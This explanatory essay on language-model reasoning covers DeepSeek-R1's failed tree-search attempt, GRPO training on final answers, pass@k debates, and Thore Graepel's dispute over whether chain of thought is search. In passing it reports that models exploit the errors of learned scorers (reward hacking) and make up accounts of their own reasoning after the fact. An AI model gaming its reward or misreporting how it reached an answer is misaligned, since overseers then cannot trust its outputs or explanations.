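A trained agent could still benefit from checking actions it can't undo, without simulating every click. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that looked ahead only when the agent was uncertain, and it scored 65.5%, the same as looking ahead at every step. A similar rule could reserve simulation for purchases, deletions and messages, where one wrong action does far more harm than a few seconds of delay.

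## DeepSeek-R1: long chains of thought in place of tree search

A language model can also explore alternatives within a single response, without an outside program to manage the branches. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its final answer and often drops one approach to try another. DeepSeek had also tried MCTS, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists among its failed attempts.

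### An AlphaZero loop that did not scale

DeepSeek modelled the attempt on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that the search could treat each step as an action. DeepSeek then used MCTS, guided by a value model it had already trained, to find answers to a set of training questions. It trained both models on these answers, then repeated the process with the updated models.

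The first difficulty was that a text can continue in too many ways to search them all. DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each node, but the search could then get stuck in local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Suppose the limit is four continuations per node, and the step that would solve the problem appears in 5% of the model's samples. The search then misses that step 81% of the time. Raising the limit to 20 reduces this to 36%, but over ten steps it increases the number of possible paths from about a million to about ten trillion.

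DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that could judge small steps. The value model guided every step of the search, so its quality directly affected the quality of the text. Whether a partial argument will lead to the right answer depends partly on how well the current language model can finish it, so the correct value changes as that model improves. If the value model is poor, each round of training provides little to learn from, as in AlphaZero-style training on Nim.

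DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models for its large-scale training. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning, and more trouble deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not always good enough, and human labelling is too slow for large amounts of data. DeepSeek also reported that a model trained against a learned scorer inevitably exploits the scorer's errors, and that retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. Process reward models did work well for ranking finished answers.

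DeepSeek's account of its MCTS attempt includes no scores, tree sizes or search budgets, so it is hard to say how badly the method failed. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures don't prove the approach can't work, and it accepted that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve answers. But it could not get repeated self-improvement to work. In the same month, rStar-Math reported four successful rounds of self-improvement with small models and a search that ran code at every step, so DeepSeek's negative result probably depends on the setting.

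The original method has become cheap in Go. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google, rebuilt a strong Go program during a sabbatical. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh that, thanks to AI coding tools, work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computation. Cheaper computing doesn't give text a fixed list of moves or a value function that can learn from exact results.

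### Learning from final answers

DeepSeek's successful method uses no tree and no value model. The clearest version is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone. The reward came from simple rules. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, it ran the code on tests. A second, equally weighted reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

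Go is similar in one respect. Jang points out that the game has no local reward, so a player doesn't know which move was good until the end. AlphaGo Zero dealt with this by searching before every move. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares several complete attempts at the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received an advantage of

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

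Training then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative advantage.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

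The method doesn't score individual steps, but it still favours good ones. Suppose half of the 16 answers begin with a substitution and half by squaring both sides, and three of the four right answers began with the substitution. The advantages of the eight substitution answers add up to 2.3, and those of the other eight to −2.3, so training makes the substitution more likely. Training also rewards useless detours in right answers, and only further samples can correct this.

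The table compares this with AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run.

| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4.9 million games | 5.3 million answers |
| Search before each action | 1,600 rounds | None |
| What the policy learns from | Visit proportions at every move | One advantage for the whole answer |
| Baseline for a good result | Learned value function | Average of the group |

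AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero made about the same number of attempts, but AlphaGo Zero got far more information from each one. Its visit counts showed which move the search preferred in each position and by how much, whereas R1-Zero received a single reward for a text that could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer without any reward for length, and they increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and answer length jumped.

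GRPO can only learn from successes the model already produces. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one of the two players always wins. A shortage of correct answers may partly explain why DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Those models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

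R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers. It used learned reward models for general questions, where no rule could check the answer. It included these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on preference scores could lead the model to exploit the scores.

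### Is a chain of thought a search?

A long chain of thought has many of the parts of a search. The text so far is the state, a new approach is an action, and the model's own checks are the evaluator. When a check fails, the model can return to an earlier point by restating it. DeepSeek describes the result of its training as "in-context search abilities".

One of DeepSeek's examples shows how loosely this can work. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a correct fourth-degree equation. After some further work, it breaks off, writes "wait" and "aha moment", and starts over by squaring both sides again.

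The model could have continued from the fourth-degree equation, which factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. The first factor gives the only valid solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2, and the roots of the second appear only because of the squaring. MCTS would have recorded the restart as another visit to the same branch. A chain of thought records earlier attempts only in its text, so the model may repeat an approach without using the earlier attempt.

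A single chain of thought also has advantages over a tree. The model can use what it learns in one attempt in the next, while ordinary MCTS passes only scores and visit counts between branches. The model can also reason at greater length on harder problems. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

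On the same problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of its answers would take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, but DeepSeek found voting barely helped. GPT-4o may be weaker at mathematics, so a better comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but doesn't reason at length before answering. V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME and R1 scored 79.8%. This difference reflects both the training and the longer answers.

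*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested backtracking more directly by comparing models that search within one text with models that make several independent attempts using the same amount of computation. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. It did worse on Countdown partly because the models had learned from fixed examples of search, which can lock a model into a poor strategy. Reinforcement learning improved the backtracking models considerably, while the models that made independent attempts had limited and mixed gains. Backtracking therefore seems to help most if a model can learn from results when to use it.

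R1 can still follow a wrong line of reasoning to the end, and making several independent attempts helps. DeepSeek suggests that majority voting or MCTS could complement long reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, at least one of R1's 64 attempts was right for 27 problems (90.0%), and majority voting got 26 right (86.7%). A perfect evaluator choosing among the 64 answers to each problem would therefore have gained only one problem over majority voting. To solve more than 27, a tree search would have to reach solutions that R1 did not find in 64 attempts.

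### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning on final answers might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model's existing solutions more likely. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, which counts the problems a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost always solves both, and the trained model solves only the first.

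In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that current training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that this training narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

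Other researchers objected that more attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. When Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt.

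*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning was applied to it directly, and 72.6% after it was instead trained to imitate 800,000 samples produced with R1. It apparently learned something from the stronger model's text that it did not learn from its own attempts, as one would expect if reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model can already do.

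DeepSeek also checked whether such gains need earlier exposure to the output of reasoning models. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first such model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. The model must have developed its longer reasoning from material it already had. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

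I think there is good evidence for the narrower claim that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

Longer and more varied training may extend that range. The distinction matters for tree search because the search has fewer options to explore if training leaves the model with fewer distinct approaches.

### The argument over intuition and search

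Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, recently left Google DeepMind to start a company that aims to build machines that reason. In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, he argues that language models don't reason. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises, in Chinese, the article and the dispute that followed on X.

Graepel's prime example of reasoning is AlphaGo's move 37. The policy gave the move a very low probability, but the search selected it. He compares the policy to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate thinking. He sees chain of thought as the same next-token prediction run for longer. It improves results in mathematics and programming, but it adds no separate mechanism that can test an intuitive answer and reject it.

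He lists three things that language models lack:

- an explicit record of which hypotheses they are considering, how confident they are in each and what remains open
- a separation between what they know and how they use it
- a reliable account of their own reasoning, since studies have found that models often make up an explanation after reaching an answer another way

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, praised the article and said that real reasoning must involve search, which language models can't do.

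David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all three criticisms apply equally to humans, and asked whether he himself counted as able to reason. Graepel answered that people reason poorly unaided, better with pen and paper, and well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that language models might need only similar tools, and asked whether that was what Graepel planned to build.

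Graepel's description of chain of thought is accurate, but next-token prediction doesn't rule out search. DeepMind's chess model MAV, for example, wrote out whole search trees one token at a time. Intuition can also contain the results of earlier searches. Jang said he has long found it mysterious that a network of about ten layers can replace such a deep simulation of the game tree. R1-Zero learned from whether its answers were right, so its reasoning does more than imitate how people write.

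Graepel's point that a search tree leaves a better record than a chain of thought is harder to answer. AlphaGo's tree lists the moves it considered, with each one's visit count and value, whereas a chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer. Graepel argues that this matters most in fields such as medicine, where people need to know whether a mistake came from bad evidence, a wrong assumption or a faulty inference. A search tree only partly solves the problem, however. It would show that KataGo gave a high value to a group of stones that was bound to be captured, but not why the network did so.

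Graepel proposes a system that keeps an explicit list of what is established, in doubt or ruled out. Language models would suggest the next question, calculation or experiment, and an independent judge would score each step by how much uncertainty it removes. Provers built on Lean already come close to this. They also support Duvenaud's suggestion, since h1 solved Olympiad problems by giving an ordinary language model a file, a checker and notes on its failures. Medicine and most of science have no such checker, so the judge there would be fallible.

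Another participant on X dismissed the question because language models already do so many things well. Graepel asked whether the models are reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they have produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the participant would let one decide on a medical treatment. The participant conceded that the models don't yet meet these standards, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the models' design. Graepel thinks that auditable reasoning needs a different architecture and won't emerge just from making models larger.

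Neither side has proposed a decisive test of whether models reason, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also describes the science as far from settled. It is easier to test whether search improves a model's answers.

### Trees in training

Some researchers have returned to trees to improve reinforcement learning. When several attempts share an opening, the model writes that opening only once. Eight separate answers of 4,000 tokens take 32,000 tokens. Four openings of 2,000 tokens, each with two different 2,000-token endings, also give eight answers but take only 24,000 tokens. The disadvantage is that the model tries four openings instead of eight.

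A tree also shows more precisely where an answer went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the advantage of a step is its average value in the tree minus the average reward of all finished answers to the question. Suppose a tree has eight finished answers and three are right, so the average reward is 0.375. Opening A leads to four answers, three of them right, so its advantage is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. Opening B leads to the other four, all wrong, so its advantage is −0.375. GRPO would penalise every token of the one wrong answer that began with A, whereas the tree method gives that opening a positive advantage and penalises only the later steps that led to failure.

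Zhang and colleagues also avoid having to define a reasoning step in advance, which was one of DeepSeek's difficulties. After each tool result, the model writes a short stretch of text. If it is clearly less certain about its next tokens there than in the preceding text, the program starts a new branch point. Otherwise, the model continues the same step.

Tree methods have brought modest gains over ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSearch, which uses MCTS during training, and a 2026 comparison in which another tree method, TreePO, performed about as well as GRPO and its variants. The tree version of GRPO tested on web agents also brought only small gains.

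Zhang and colleagues' learned counts beat standard MCTS by 5.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 with Qwen3-4B when used in both training and answering. Most of the gain came from answering, while better training added only 1.2 and 1.7 points, respectively. A tree that takes more compute than plain sampling needs a larger advantage than this to be worthwhile, unless sharing openings saves enough compute to make up the difference.

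### What developers disclose

DeepSeek published more about its training than most of its competitors. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% with best-of-N, where a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. The last result shows that a good scorer can still greatly improve the accuracy of a model that reasons at length.

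Later descriptions have been vaguer. In 2025, Google said that Gemini's Deep Think mode generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before answering, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 Pro uses parallel computation. Both descriptions would fit voting, a discussion between drafts or a tree search. Anthropic said that for some of its programming results, Claude made several attempts, a program discarded those that failed the visible tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest, which is also best-of-N.

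The companies have not said whether tree search produced any of the training data for their current models, or how parallel attempts exchange information. They also rarely report how many tokens the discarded attempts used, so outside researchers can't tell whether parallel reasoning does better than a single chain of thought of the same total length.
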